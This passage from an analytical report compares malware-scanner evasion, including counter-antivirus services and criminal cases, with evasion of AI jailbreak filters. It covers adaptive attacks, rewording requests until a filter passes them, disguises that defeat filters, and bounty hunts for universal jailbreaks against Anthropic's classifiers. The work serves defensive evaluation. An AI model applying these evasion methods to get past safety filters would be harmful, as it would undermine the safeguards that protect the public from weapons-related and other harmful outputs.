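More recent measurements show how much the outcome depends on the classifier. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained and tested 30 static detectors on the same data and the same tests. On ordinary files, 26 of them scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The researchers then altered malware by increasing amounts and gave each detector a robustness score, roughly the average share of altered files it still caught. These scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.80, and 19 of the 26 detectors that had done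 well on ordinary files scored below 0.2.

One neural network that treats a program as a picture scored 0.97 on ordinary files and 0.01 for robustness. A much simpler model that uses features chosen by experts scored highest on both measures. Several detectors designed to have mathematical guarantees against small changes were less robust than the ordinary versions of the same models, because the test also included large changes. All 30 detectors were static, and the researchers tested robustness only on unpacked programs, so the scores don't show how any of the detectors would perform on packed ones.

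Košťál and Jureček published two collections of altered malware in May 2026, containing 44,347 and 33,596 files (*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*). Of the files that EMBER, an older static classifier, had caught before alteration, it missed 98.4% in the first collection and 92.2% in the second afterwards. But EMBER was a weak test, since it had caught only 42% and 73% of the originals. The newer EMBER2024 classifier had caught 97.6% of the originals in the first collection, and the researchers' tools rarely evaded it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they checked on VirusTotal also resisted well, although some other engines did badly. The researchers did not check that the altered files still worked, so some that passed may no longer have been harmful.

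The best-performing detector in *EXE-Bench* was also a version of EMBER, the type of model that failed on 98.4% of files in the other test. The two versions had different training data and thresholds, but the tests also counted different things. *EXE-Bench* counts how many altered files a detector catches. Košťál and Jureček made several versions of each file and generally kept the one that EMBER scored as least suspicious, so their figure is closer to the share of files for which at least one attempt succeeded. Even against a detector that catches 80% of attempts, 20 independent attempts with the same malware would have a 99% chance of getting at least one through.

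Košťál and Jureček also retrained a classifier after adding altered malware that they had deliberately labelled as harmless. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that passed rose from 26% to 93%. The classifier's score on ordinary files hardly changed, so a vendor that relied on an ordinary test set would not have noticed the problem. Adding altered files with correct labels generally made the classifier harder to evade.

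Using several layers helps, but how much depends on what the attacker knows. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues attacked OBELISK with altered files under different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. In the slowest and most robust version of the system, signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker did. Attackers could realistically learn the signatures, because vendors often store them on customers' machines. The fastest version was easier to beat, since a file that the static classifier confidently passed never reached the emulator. Its behavioural classifier, which had the least training data, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

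The researchers aimed all these attacks at the signatures and the static classifier, or at a substitute for it, and then tested the resulting files on the whole system. They didn't use the system's final verdicts to improve the files, because waiting for the emulator would have taken too long. They expect that an attacker patient enough to use those verdicts would succeed at least as often.

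## Criminal cases: attackers who scan their own files first

An attacker can scan a malicious file before sending it to see whether antivirus software will flag it. For a fee, counter-antivirus services run the file through many vendors' engines and report which ones flag it, without sharing the file with the vendors. US court cases and Dutch police statements show that criminals behind some very costly attacks have used such services. Repeated checking can remove almost all the reassurance of a clean result, but nobody knows what share of attackers do it.

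### Scan4You

Scan4You opened in 2009. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, it used more than 35 antivirus engines and charged $0.15 per scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans. Anyone could sign up, and several smaller services resold its scans, some to Spanish or German speakers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service* calls Scan4You the largest service of its kind at its height, with at least thousands of users.

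The department describes two customers. One used Scan4You to test malware that thieves later used in shops across the United States to steal about 40 million credit and debit card numbers and about 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. The other customer developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that criminals used to infect over 11 million computers and that led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. The developer connected Scan4You directly to the toolkit so that users could scan files without visiting the Scan4You website. Checking files against antivirus engines therefore seems to have been a built-in part of making malware, at least with Citadel.

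Trend Micro, the antivirus vendor whose product the Montréal researchers tested, came across Scan4You in the summer of 2012 while investigating a gang that spread malware through hacked advertising systems. Its staff noticed that someone in Latvia was checking whether Trend Micro already blocked the gang's web addresses, minutes before the gang began using them. The checks came from Scan4You, and from 2014 Trend Micro shared what it learned with the FBI. The service went offline in May 2017, after its two operators, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs, were arrested and extradited to the United States.

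Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018, according to LSM's *Latvian national sentenced to 14 years in US prison over hacking*. In May, after a five-day trial, a jury convicted Bondars of two counts of conspiracy and one of computer intrusion. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* reports that the court found a loss of $20.5 billion, although the only two losses it quantifies total about $0.8 billion. Three appeal judges upheld the decision in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, an opinion written by Diaz (2020).

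### AVCheck and its successors

On 27 May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down another large service, AVCheck, and two linked sites that sold crypting. Crypting uses software, often a packer, to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. Customers could therefore buy crypting and test the result through related businesses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that authorities seized four domains and a server after undercover purchases confirmed that the services were designed for cybercrime.

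Court documents in the case allege that email addresses and other data connect the services to known ransomware groups with victims in the United States and abroad. The department's statement doesn't name the groups or describe a particular attack, so there is much less public evidence about AVCheck's customers than about Scan4You's. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* adds that suspects in Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware services, "commonly made use of services such as AVCheck". This is the broadest official statement about how common the practice is, but it gives no numbers and covers only people whom police were already investigating for large malware operations.

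In January 2026, Dutch prosecutors announced the arrest of a 33-year-old Dutchman at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that he had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure. Data from the site's servers had led investigators to him and to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped him, according to Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network*. No court had ruled on his guilt when these reports appeared.

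Other services were ready to replace AVCheck. eSentire's *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck, Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives* lists five that criminals were using after the seizure, at least one of which had been advertising on a hacking forum two weeks before the seizure. The security company also found a seller of crypting software advertising with a scan report in which only one of 40 engines had flagged the disguised file. Operation Endgame's published list of actions includes no counter-antivirus service among its targets for 2026, but it also omits the AVCheck seizure, so police may well be pursuing the successors.

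### Why criminals pay for privacy

VirusTotal also runs files through dozens of engines, and anyone can use it. But it shares files with antivirus vendors, and heise online's *Operation Endgame* notes that it stores every file it receives. A criminal who tests unreleased malware there therefore gives vendors a copy of each version before the attack. The vendors can then write signatures for the final version or for features the versions share.

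Scan4You therefore made privacy its main selling point and promised not to send files to the vendors. eSentire reports that one of AVCheck's successors displays the words "No Distribution" in red. To keep this promise, the operator has to run dozens of antivirus products, update them constantly and stop each one from reporting to its maker. Trend Micro estimates that Scan4You earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, much less than criminals could make from bank fraud.

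VirusTotal's sharing makes testing there risky but doesn't guarantee that vendors will catch the file. A vendor that receives a copy still has to recognise it as malicious, and a file that no engine flags has little to distinguish it from harmless new files. In Haq and colleagues' data, even publicly shared malware was only slightly better detected a month later. Still, some criminals evidently thought it was worth paying to avoid the risk.

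Scan4You's customers paid for privacy but didn't always get it. The service also let them check web addresses, and it sent these checks to Trend Micro's servers without warning them. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* says that malware authors usually made such checks just before a new campaign, and that the company could often block the addresses before the attackers used them. Testing against a scanner can therefore help the defender if the vendor sees the tests, as an AI developer can when people test a filter on its servers. Antivirus vendors usually can't see tests of files, because criminals run the antivirus products on their own machines.

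### What repeated checking does to the risk

If each version of a malicious file has a 1% chance of passing a scanner, independently of the others, the chance that the scanner flags all of 100 versions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 63%.

| Chance that one version passes | At least one of 10 passes | At least one of 100 passes | At least one of 1,000 passes |
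|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a scanner misses a tenth as much malware, an attacker needs about ten times as many scans to find a file that gets past it, but 1,000 scans cost only 30 cents at Scan4You's monthly rate.

In the earlier example of 10,000 files, suppose the makers of all 100 harmful files kept revising each one and checking it against the company's scanner until it passed. All 100 would get through, along with 9,801 of the 9,900 harmless files. The chance that a file marked clean is harmful would then be 100 out of 9,901, or 1.01%.

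The risk was 1% before the scan, and the scan raises it slightly because all 99 files it flags and removes are harmless. In the formula for updating on a clean result, the miss rate is now 100%, so the odds of harm are multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.99.

Attackers can do most of this damage with a limited number of tries. If each of the 100 gives up after 100 versions, about 63 of them will succeed. The chance that a file that scans clean is malicious is then 63 in 9,864, or about 1 in 160, compared with 1 in 9,802 if none of them had scanned their files first.

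Scanning a file with more antivirus engines helps less than it seems to, because attackers can test against many engines too. Scan4You's customers could check against more than 35 at once. If an attacker kept changing a file until it passed six particular engines, clean results from those six are no evidence that it is safe. Having to pass six engines does make it harder to find a version that gets through, but less so when the engines miss the same files.

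### Testing the assumptions

The 63% figure depends heavily on the versions being independent. If every version passes for 1% of malicious programs and none passes for the other 99%, the average chance of passing is still 1%, but making 100 versions of one program gives an attacker no better chance than making one. Real versions of a program have much in common, and a scanner that recognises a shared feature will flag them all. But an attacker who sees which versions pass can learn from the results and do better than independent guessing. The choice of disguise alone can make a great difference, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with ransomware.

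Checking also costs a little money. At Scan4You's prices, 100 scans cost $15 individually or 3 cents at the monthly rate. Making the versions takes time or a paid crypting service, and that probably costs more than the scans. The customer also has to trust the operator. TechNadu's *Operation Endgame* reports that police obtained AVCheck's user database, including email addresses and payment details, by exploiting its administrators' mistakes. The risk of ending up in such a database may deter a cautious criminal more than the price does.

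A clean result from a counter-antivirus service applies only to the engines as they were at the time of the scan. Vendors may update their signatures before the victim receives the file. An attacker can reduce this risk by checking just before the attack, as Scan4You's customers did with web addresses. An update a week later protects better against mass attacks than against targeted ones, because malware that spreads widely is likely to reach the vendors soon, while a file sent to a single company may never reach them.

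The service's engines may also work differently from the victim's. An operator who disconnects a product from its maker to keep files private may lose the detection that runs on the maker's servers. In AV-Comparatives' test of March 2026, the average consumer product missed 8.8% of malicious files offline and 3.2% online. If every file missed online was also missed offline, only about 36% of the files missed offline were also missed online. This is a rough guide, since nobody had adapted those files to evade detection, but it suggests that checking offline can make an attacker too optimistic. The victim's product may also stop the malware once it runs, although eSentire writes that criminals now test against some products that companies use to detect attacks in progress.

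But an attacker doesn't need to evade every engine. Prosecutors said Scan4You's engines included products that protected major US retailers, banks and government agencies. A thief who knows which product a victim uses only has to get past that one, and a thief who sends malware to many victims can tolerate a few detections. If the one engine that flagged the crypting seller's file protected one victim in 40, the other 39 would still be exposed.

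### How many attackers check first

The example's last assumption, that every attacker scans their files first, is certainly too pessimistic. The table shows how the risk changes if only some of the 100 harmful files come from attackers who scanned until they got a clean result, and the scanner catches 99% of the rest.

| Harmful files checked until clean | Harmful files that pass | Risk in a clean file | Checked files as a share of those that pass |
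|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 9,802 | none |
| 1 | about 2 | about 1 in 4,900 | about half |
| 10 | about 11 | about 1 in 900 | about 92% |
| 50 | about 51 | about 1 in 195 | about 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 in 99 | all |

Even if only one harmful file in 100 comes from an attacker who scanned it first, such files make up about half of the malware that gets through. Attackers who scan their files first could therefore be rare and still account for much of what a good scanner misses.

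The case records don't show which row is closest to the truth. Scan4You had thousands of users, but nobody knows how many malware authors there were in total. The number of scans is also very uncertain. If the service's estimated $15,000 a month came entirely from single scans, customers bought 100,000 scans a month. If it came entirely from monthly plans, 500 customers could have run up to 50 million. Trend Micro tracked the service for years, but it mainly saw checks of web addresses, and it published only the trend in a sample of those checks.

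Some evidence suggests that many attackers manage without scanning their files first. When Scan4You closed, Trend Micro expected its users to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor still online. It saw no significant growth there and concluded that most of Scan4You's users had stopped using a public service. If so, they can't have found it essential. But they could have moved to a service that Trend Micro couldn't see, or set up their own scanners, as some experienced gangs had done. Rove Digital, an Estonian click-fraud gang, had a private scanner by 2009. After AVCheck closed, eSentire saw criminals move to other services, though, like Trend Micro, it published no figures.

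Data on new malware is also hard to interpret. On the first day of Haq and colleagues' record, 64% of engines flagged the average sample, so many malware authors probably don't check their files before release, or settle for passing a few engines. But that record began days after people had submitted the samples, so some files could have passed every engine when they were released. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that every engine on VirusTotal passed at first. Successful checking would produce that result, but the files could also have passed simply because they were new.

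Criminal cases are a biased sample as well. Police and prosecutors concentrate on services with many customers and crimes with large losses, and they have little reason to describe customers who tested a file but failed to infect anyone. The public statements also leave out how many versions the card thieves' supplier tested, which antivirus product the retailer used, and whether that product would have caught an unchecked version. The theft is therefore evidence that serious criminals check their malware first, but not of how much the checking contributed.

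The share of attackers who scan their files first probably depends on the target. Someone who hopes to steal 40 million card numbers can afford 15 cents for a scan, while someone who sends old malware to millions of strangers may not care if most of it gets caught. A large retailer should therefore expect more of its incoming malware to have already passed a scan than a household should, so a clean result should reassure the retailer less.

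## Experiments on filters for jailbreaks and dangerous outputs

Someone who wants a harmful answer from an AI model can reword a request until it gets through, much as Scan4You's customers altered malware until antivirus scanners missed it. Most published tests of safety filters don't allow for this, because they send each filter a fixed list of requests and count how many it blocks. In such tests, the best filters block about 95% of plainly harmful requests with very few false alarms, but a filter that does this well can still miss most requests of an unfamiliar kind. Some recent papers report that their filters also work against attackers who adapt, though the simulated attackers had limited time and information.

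### How a filter reaches a verdict

Most filters are themselves language models, often much smaller than the model they protect. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, describe one they developed with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer service assistant runs on a language model. They trained GPT-2, a small and fairly old language model, on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe requests to tell the two apart, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. They used only requests of under 100 characters because Transurban's customers write short ones, so the filter learned to recognize harmful requests written in short, ordinary sentences.

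A filter can also do without special training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask an existing language model to mark each request from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. For each question, the filter averages the likelier marks, weighted by the probability the model gives them. It then combines the two results:

score = ½ × malicious mark + ½ × (100 − benign mark)

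The filter blocks any request that scores above 50. A request with a malicious mark of 70 and a benign mark of 20 scores 75, so the filter blocks it.

Raising the weight of the malicious mark from 40% to 50% of the score cut the share of 1,000 jailbreaks that passed the filter from 37% to 1.3%, but it also raised the share of harmless, harmful-sounding requests that the filter blocked from 1.1% to 6.3%. At 70%, the filter passed 1.4% of the jailbreaks and blocked 16.4% of the harmless requests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used 50% for their main results. They also chose how many of the possible marks to include in the average. Their choice let through 1.3% of these jailbreaks, while the five alternatives they tried let through between 7.5% and 8.5%. The main results include the same 1,000 jailbreaks used to compare these settings, so the published miss rate may be lower than the rate on new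 ones.

An input filter checks the request before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. *TRACE* (2026) also tests filters on the reasoning that some models write out before answering. The filter in *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares each request with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, and each answer with about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced.

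Chang and colleagues tested their filter, which screens both the request and the answer, on jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from a model. The input screen missed 13.7% of them, and the output screen caught only about a sixth of those, so 11.5% got past both. Like antivirus engines, the two screens often missed the same attacks. Checking the request took about seven seconds, and checking the answer took nearly four more.

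### What false alarms cost

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how false alarms from safety filters affect AI agents that carry out physical tasks. Without a filter, the agent completed 61.9% of a set of safe tasks. With a filter that wrongly flagged 26.8% of them, it completed 45.2%, more than a quarter fewer than without a filter. With a filter that wrongly flagged 2.7%, it completed 59.2%.

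As in Axelsson's example, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. GuardrailAgent catches 93.9% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless requests. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were jailbreaks, it would block about 94 jailbreaks and 158 harmless requests.

The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. SelfGrader flagged none of 314 mathematics and programming problems, 1.4% of general instructions and 6.3% of harmless requests that sound harmful. A service whose users often ask about medicines or crime will therefore see more false alarms than SelfGrader's published average of 1.9%, while one that helps with homework will see fewer. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) calls its false alarm rates "apparent" because nobody had fully checked that the supposedly harmless test questions were harmless.

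Collections of harmful examples contain mistakes too. GuardrailAgent flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it resembled a prompt in a public collection of jailbreaks. That prompt was also an ordinary request for help planning a trip. Antivirus researchers have the same problem when they train a detector on other engines' false alarms.

### What counts as a successful attack

Many papers report an attack success rate, which counts an attempt only if it gets past the filter and the model then gives a harmful answer. A model that refuses most jailbreaks can therefore make a poor filter look good. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried six kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3, a model from Meta, and on average only 10% of attempts succeeded without any filter. When Llama Guard, Meta's own filter, checked the requests first, the success rate was 9.2%, even though the filter let 70% of the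 attempts through. On a newer model from Alibaba, the success rate was 0.1% without a filter, so even a filter that blocked nothing would have scored almost perfectly.

The attack success rate is the right measure of the whole system's safety. To interpret a clean result from an input filter, one needs to know the share of harmful requests that pass it. For an output filter, that share can be misleading, because the filter should pass the answer when the model has refused the request.

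In most of these tests, another language model judges whether an answer was harmful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that theirs is reliable. Chang and colleagues use an automated judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1, and they count a jailbreak as successful from 0.6 upwards, so a different cut-off would change their results. Their filter missed 6.1% of all jailbreak attempts but 11.5% of those the judge counted as successful, so the jailbreaks that mattered most were harder to catch.

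### An independent comparison

Most figures on how well filters work come from the people who built them. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells filters, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the project a grant. Some of the systems were specialised filters, and the others were general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers asked to judge whether a text was harmful.

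The researchers used 1,100 plainly harmful requests and 300 plainly harmless ones, and a matching set of answers for the output filters. For the jailbreak test, they disguised harmful and harmless requests in the same ways and added examples from other collections. The table's last column applies the formula for a clean result to some of their figures.

| System | What it screened | Detection rate | False alarm rate | A clean result divides the odds of harm by |
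|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Plain requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 20 |
| Ministral 3B | Plain requests | 92.9% | 1.7% | 14 |
| Qwen3Guard | Answers | 95.8% | 0.0% | 24 |
| Ministral 3B | Answers | 96.1% | 6.9% | 24 |
| Lakera Guard | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Jailbreaks | 90.5% | 15.9% | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Jailbreaks | 77.7% | 14.4% | 3.8 |

Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but a clean result from it was no stronger evidence of safety than one from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which missed almost five times as many. Lakera Guard also flagged most harmless requests that came in the same disguises, so it seems to have reacted largely to the disguise, as antivirus engines reacted to packing. Blocking all disguised requests may do little harm on a public chatbot, where honest users rarely disguise theirs, but it would be a poor policy for a service whose users often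 write role-play or paste in encoded text.

The false alarm rate of 0.0% was measured on 300 harmless requests, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1%. Waibl and colleagues also left out all borderline requests, which are the hardest to judge.

Catch rates also varied widely between disguises, which the averages don't show. For one disguise, the median system caught only 12% of requests, and 17 of the 19 systems in the jailbreak test missed more than half. A system's average would be irrelevant to an attacker who found that disguise.

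Small details of a test set can affect the scores. In a first run, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of harmful requests, more than any other system. The researchers doubted this result because a related model had written some of the requests. When they used another model to reword those requests, Ministral's score fell to 94%, doubling its miss rate, while no other system's score changed much.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, used an earlier version of this benchmark and found that general models easily beat specialised filters. In the 2026 comparison, the two performed equally well on plain requests and answers, and the specialised filters were about five times faster, but general models still did better on jailbreaks.

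Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that software tailors to a particular target, and no simulated attacker could revise a request after a filter blocked it. Their results are good evidence about which filter to buy, but they don't show how long any filter would withstand someone who keeps trying.

### Requests of an unfamiliar kind

A filter can miss many unsafe requests even when nobody has tailored them to it. Before building their own filter, Yang and colleagues tested an existing one, Llama Guard, on 100 unsafe requests in plain language. It blocked 72% of them. They then rewrote each request in three ways that they expected to be unfamiliar to the filter, while keeping the meaning the same. Llama Guard blocked 50% of the first kind, 20% of the second and 12% of the third.

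With only 100 requests of each kind, the figures could be off by up to ten percentage points. That could explain the gap between the last two kinds, but not the drop of at least 22 points from plain requests. But Yang and colleagues were arguing for a new kind of filter and chose the three methods themselves. Their test shows how badly a filter can fail on unfamiliar requests, but it is little evidence of how often filters receive them.

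*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports an even larger drop. The best of ten filters, Qwen3Guard, correctly judged 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Since 135 of the new prompts were harmful, Qwen3Guard must have caught between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones.

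Young suggests that the filter's training data may have included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the new ones may have been harder. People writing new prompts for such a study also probably favor ones they expect to work. The filter with the smallest drop, 6.5 points, had judged only 56% of the public prompts correctly, so it was more consistent mainly because its accuracy was low to begin with. Two filters sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it.

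Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the effect of familiarity more directly, using 105,000 prompts from 18 existing collections. Classifiers are usually trained on part of each collection and tested on the rest. In this kind of test, Fomin's classifier rated a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested the classifier on each collection after training it only on the others, this fell to 91.2%, which means it ranked the prompts wrongly 22 times as often.

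Many of the prompt collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. Fomin trained a second classifier only to name the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Malware classifiers took the same shortcut when they learned to recognise packers. The only change here was who had collected the prompts, and no attacker was involved.

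*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, a detector that scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on an unseen one. Its makers designed it to catch prompt injection, or instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. The unseen set contained direct harmful requests instead, and this mismatch may explain much of the failure.

Yang and colleagues propose continuing to train their filter, AdaptiveGuard, after release. It detects prompts that differ from its training data and learns from them. In tests on ten kinds of jailbreak, it typically needed two examples of a new kind to reach its best detection rate on others of that kind. When one copy of the filter learned all ten kinds in turn, it caught between 98% and 100% of jailbreaks on average.

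This is encouraging, because a developer whose filter runs on its own servers can see new jailbreaks as they arrive. But in these tests the filter learned only from jailbreaks. The published figures imply that it also marks about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. If 1% of all prompts were jailbreaks, nearly four in five of the prompts it marked would be ordinary, and someone would have to remove these or the filter would learn to block them too.

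### When the test adapts to the filter

In an adaptive test, the attacker can change each attempt based on the result of the last one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and fully or substantially broke them all, though the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most. Some of the defences were filters, and others changed a model's instructions or training.

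Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. They criticise developers for reusing old lists of jailbreaks and for running general-purpose attack programs on small budgets without adapting them to the defence.

Perhaps few real attackers have such resources, and a filter that makes attacks harder may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues showed that the original tests greatly overstated how well most of the twelve defences would withstand a determined attacker. They did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so their result doesn't show that the twelve were worthless.

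Later papers on filters more often include adaptive tests. The table compares two papers that do with AdaptiveGuard, which used only fixed tests. In all three cases, the developers tested their own filter.

| Filter | Simulated attacker's effort | What the attacker saw | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | One fixed rewrite per request | Nothing | Not measured |
| SelfGrader | Up to 200 queries per request in one test, a five-step search in another | The model's answers, and possibly the filter's response | 2.7% |
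| GuardrailAgent | Up to 20 rounds of rewording | A score from one part of the filter | 1.4% |

SelfGrader's result is the more impressive of the two. The attacks in its three main adaptive tests succeeded for 51% of harmful requests against unfiltered Llama 3, so they were effective. With SelfGrader in place, they succeeded for 8 of 300 requests, or about 3%. With Llama Guard checking the requests instead, they succeeded for 43%.

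But this result is partly due to the model, Llama 3, which refused most of the adapted requests that got past SelfGrader. On average, 8.3% of the adapted requests got past the filter, compared with 2.5% in the fixed tests, and in one of the three adapted tests 20% did. For these three tests, Zhang, Hu and colleagues followed the approach of *SoK* (2025), a general framework for evaluating filters, and used existing attack programs with modest budgets, which is close to what Nasr and colleagues had criticised. It is also unclear how much the attacker learned from the filter, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention the filter's feedback when they report the results, but only the model's feedback when they describe the attack setup.

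Another test used jailbreaks modified to target the filter's own decision, and SelfGrader let none through. But the same attack didn't work well against other filters either. Llama Guard let through 56% of the original jailbreaks and only 47% of the modified ones, so SelfGrader's result is weak evidence that it can resist attacks on the filter.

SelfGrader also depends heavily on the model that does the grading. With Vicuna, an older model, it let through 18.5% of jailbreaks on average in the fixed tests, including 55% of those collected from real users. Vicuna had to use a coarser scale, from 0 to 9, but Llama 3 let through only 6% on the same scale, so most of the difference comes from the model.

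GuardrailAgent's 1.4% is less reassuring than it looks. The simulated attacker reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to make them less similar to the known ones in the filter's collection, and stopped once the similarity score was low enough. After rewording, 16.1% passed the similarity check, but only 3.3% passed the whole input screen. The original jailbreaks had succeeded more often, with 6.9% passing the input screen and 4.9% producing a harmful answer.

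A real attacker would notice that rewording made the attack less successful and go back to the original. Someone free to use either version would have succeeded with at least 4.9% of the requests, and with as many as 6.3% if the two versions worked on different requests. An attacker who could see the final verdict could also have kept trying after passing the first check.

Chang and colleagues also added text meant to confuse the filter to the same jailbreaks. They report that this text never reliably manipulated the filter's reasoning, but the most effective of the five kinds lowered the input screen's detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9%, roughly doubling its miss rate. The screen's collection of known jailbreaks and research summaries also covered several of the attack methods in the test. The filter caught nearly all jailbreaks that followed a fixed template, but only 70% to 91% of those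 from two methods that revise a request in response to the model's answers.

Both filters did better than the established ones in the same papers. But developers have little reason to look for the attack that would ruin their results, and most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' own tests. A low attack success rate is better evidence that a filter works when outsiders have tried hard to raise it, so some developers pay outsiders to try.

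### From a test score to a claim

Young tested the same version of Qwen3Guard as Waibl and colleagues, though perhaps with different settings. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. If the harmful ones resemble Waibl and colleagues' plain requests, a request that passes the filter has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being harmful. If they resemble Young's new prompts, the chance is about 1 in 135, hardly better than the 1 in 100 before screening.

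Both figures can be right, because each applies to requests like those in its own test. If a filter misses 5% of a fixed set, its developer can fairly claim that it stops about 95% of similar known attempts. The score doesn't support the same claim about new kinds of request, or about a user who tries again after several failed attempts.

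## Bounties and expert tests of filters in use

Some AI developers now run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report a way past their filters. Public bodies and independent groups also test the filters with their own experts. These tests come closer to a real attack than most tests in research papers, because skilled people choose what to try and learn from what fails. The best filters have withstood attempts by hundreds of such people for weeks. But by late 2025, specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a way past every system whose safeguards they had tested.

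Most of these tests look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with each one.

### Anthropic's two tests of 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large bounty. The company received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, experienced testers and motivated newcomers. Over two months, participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter screened their queries and another screened the answers. About 183 participants were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them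 at least three times. A universal jailbreak would earn up to $15,000, and a partial success less.

The rules were fairly generous to participants. Anthropic told them how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if another language model rated it as containing at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model would give. The researchers estimate from usage logs and participants' reports that the group spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400.

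Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had answers to more than five. One report seemed at first to be a complete success, but its author had benefited from a bug in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the output filter had flagged a problem.

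The filters also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a change small enough to be chance, and required 23.7% more computation. Artificially generated jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time with these filters and 86% of the time without them. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader range of weapons, the filters refused about 1.7% of traffic, so the narrower coverage partly explains the 0.38-point figure.

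In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a filtered Claude for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

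### A cheaper successor

The 2025 filters judged questions and answers separately, and further tests revealed weaknesses in that approach. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three replacements. The first reads each answer together with the question. The second saves money by having a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The third replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

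Testers attacked each system to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter system | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
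|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
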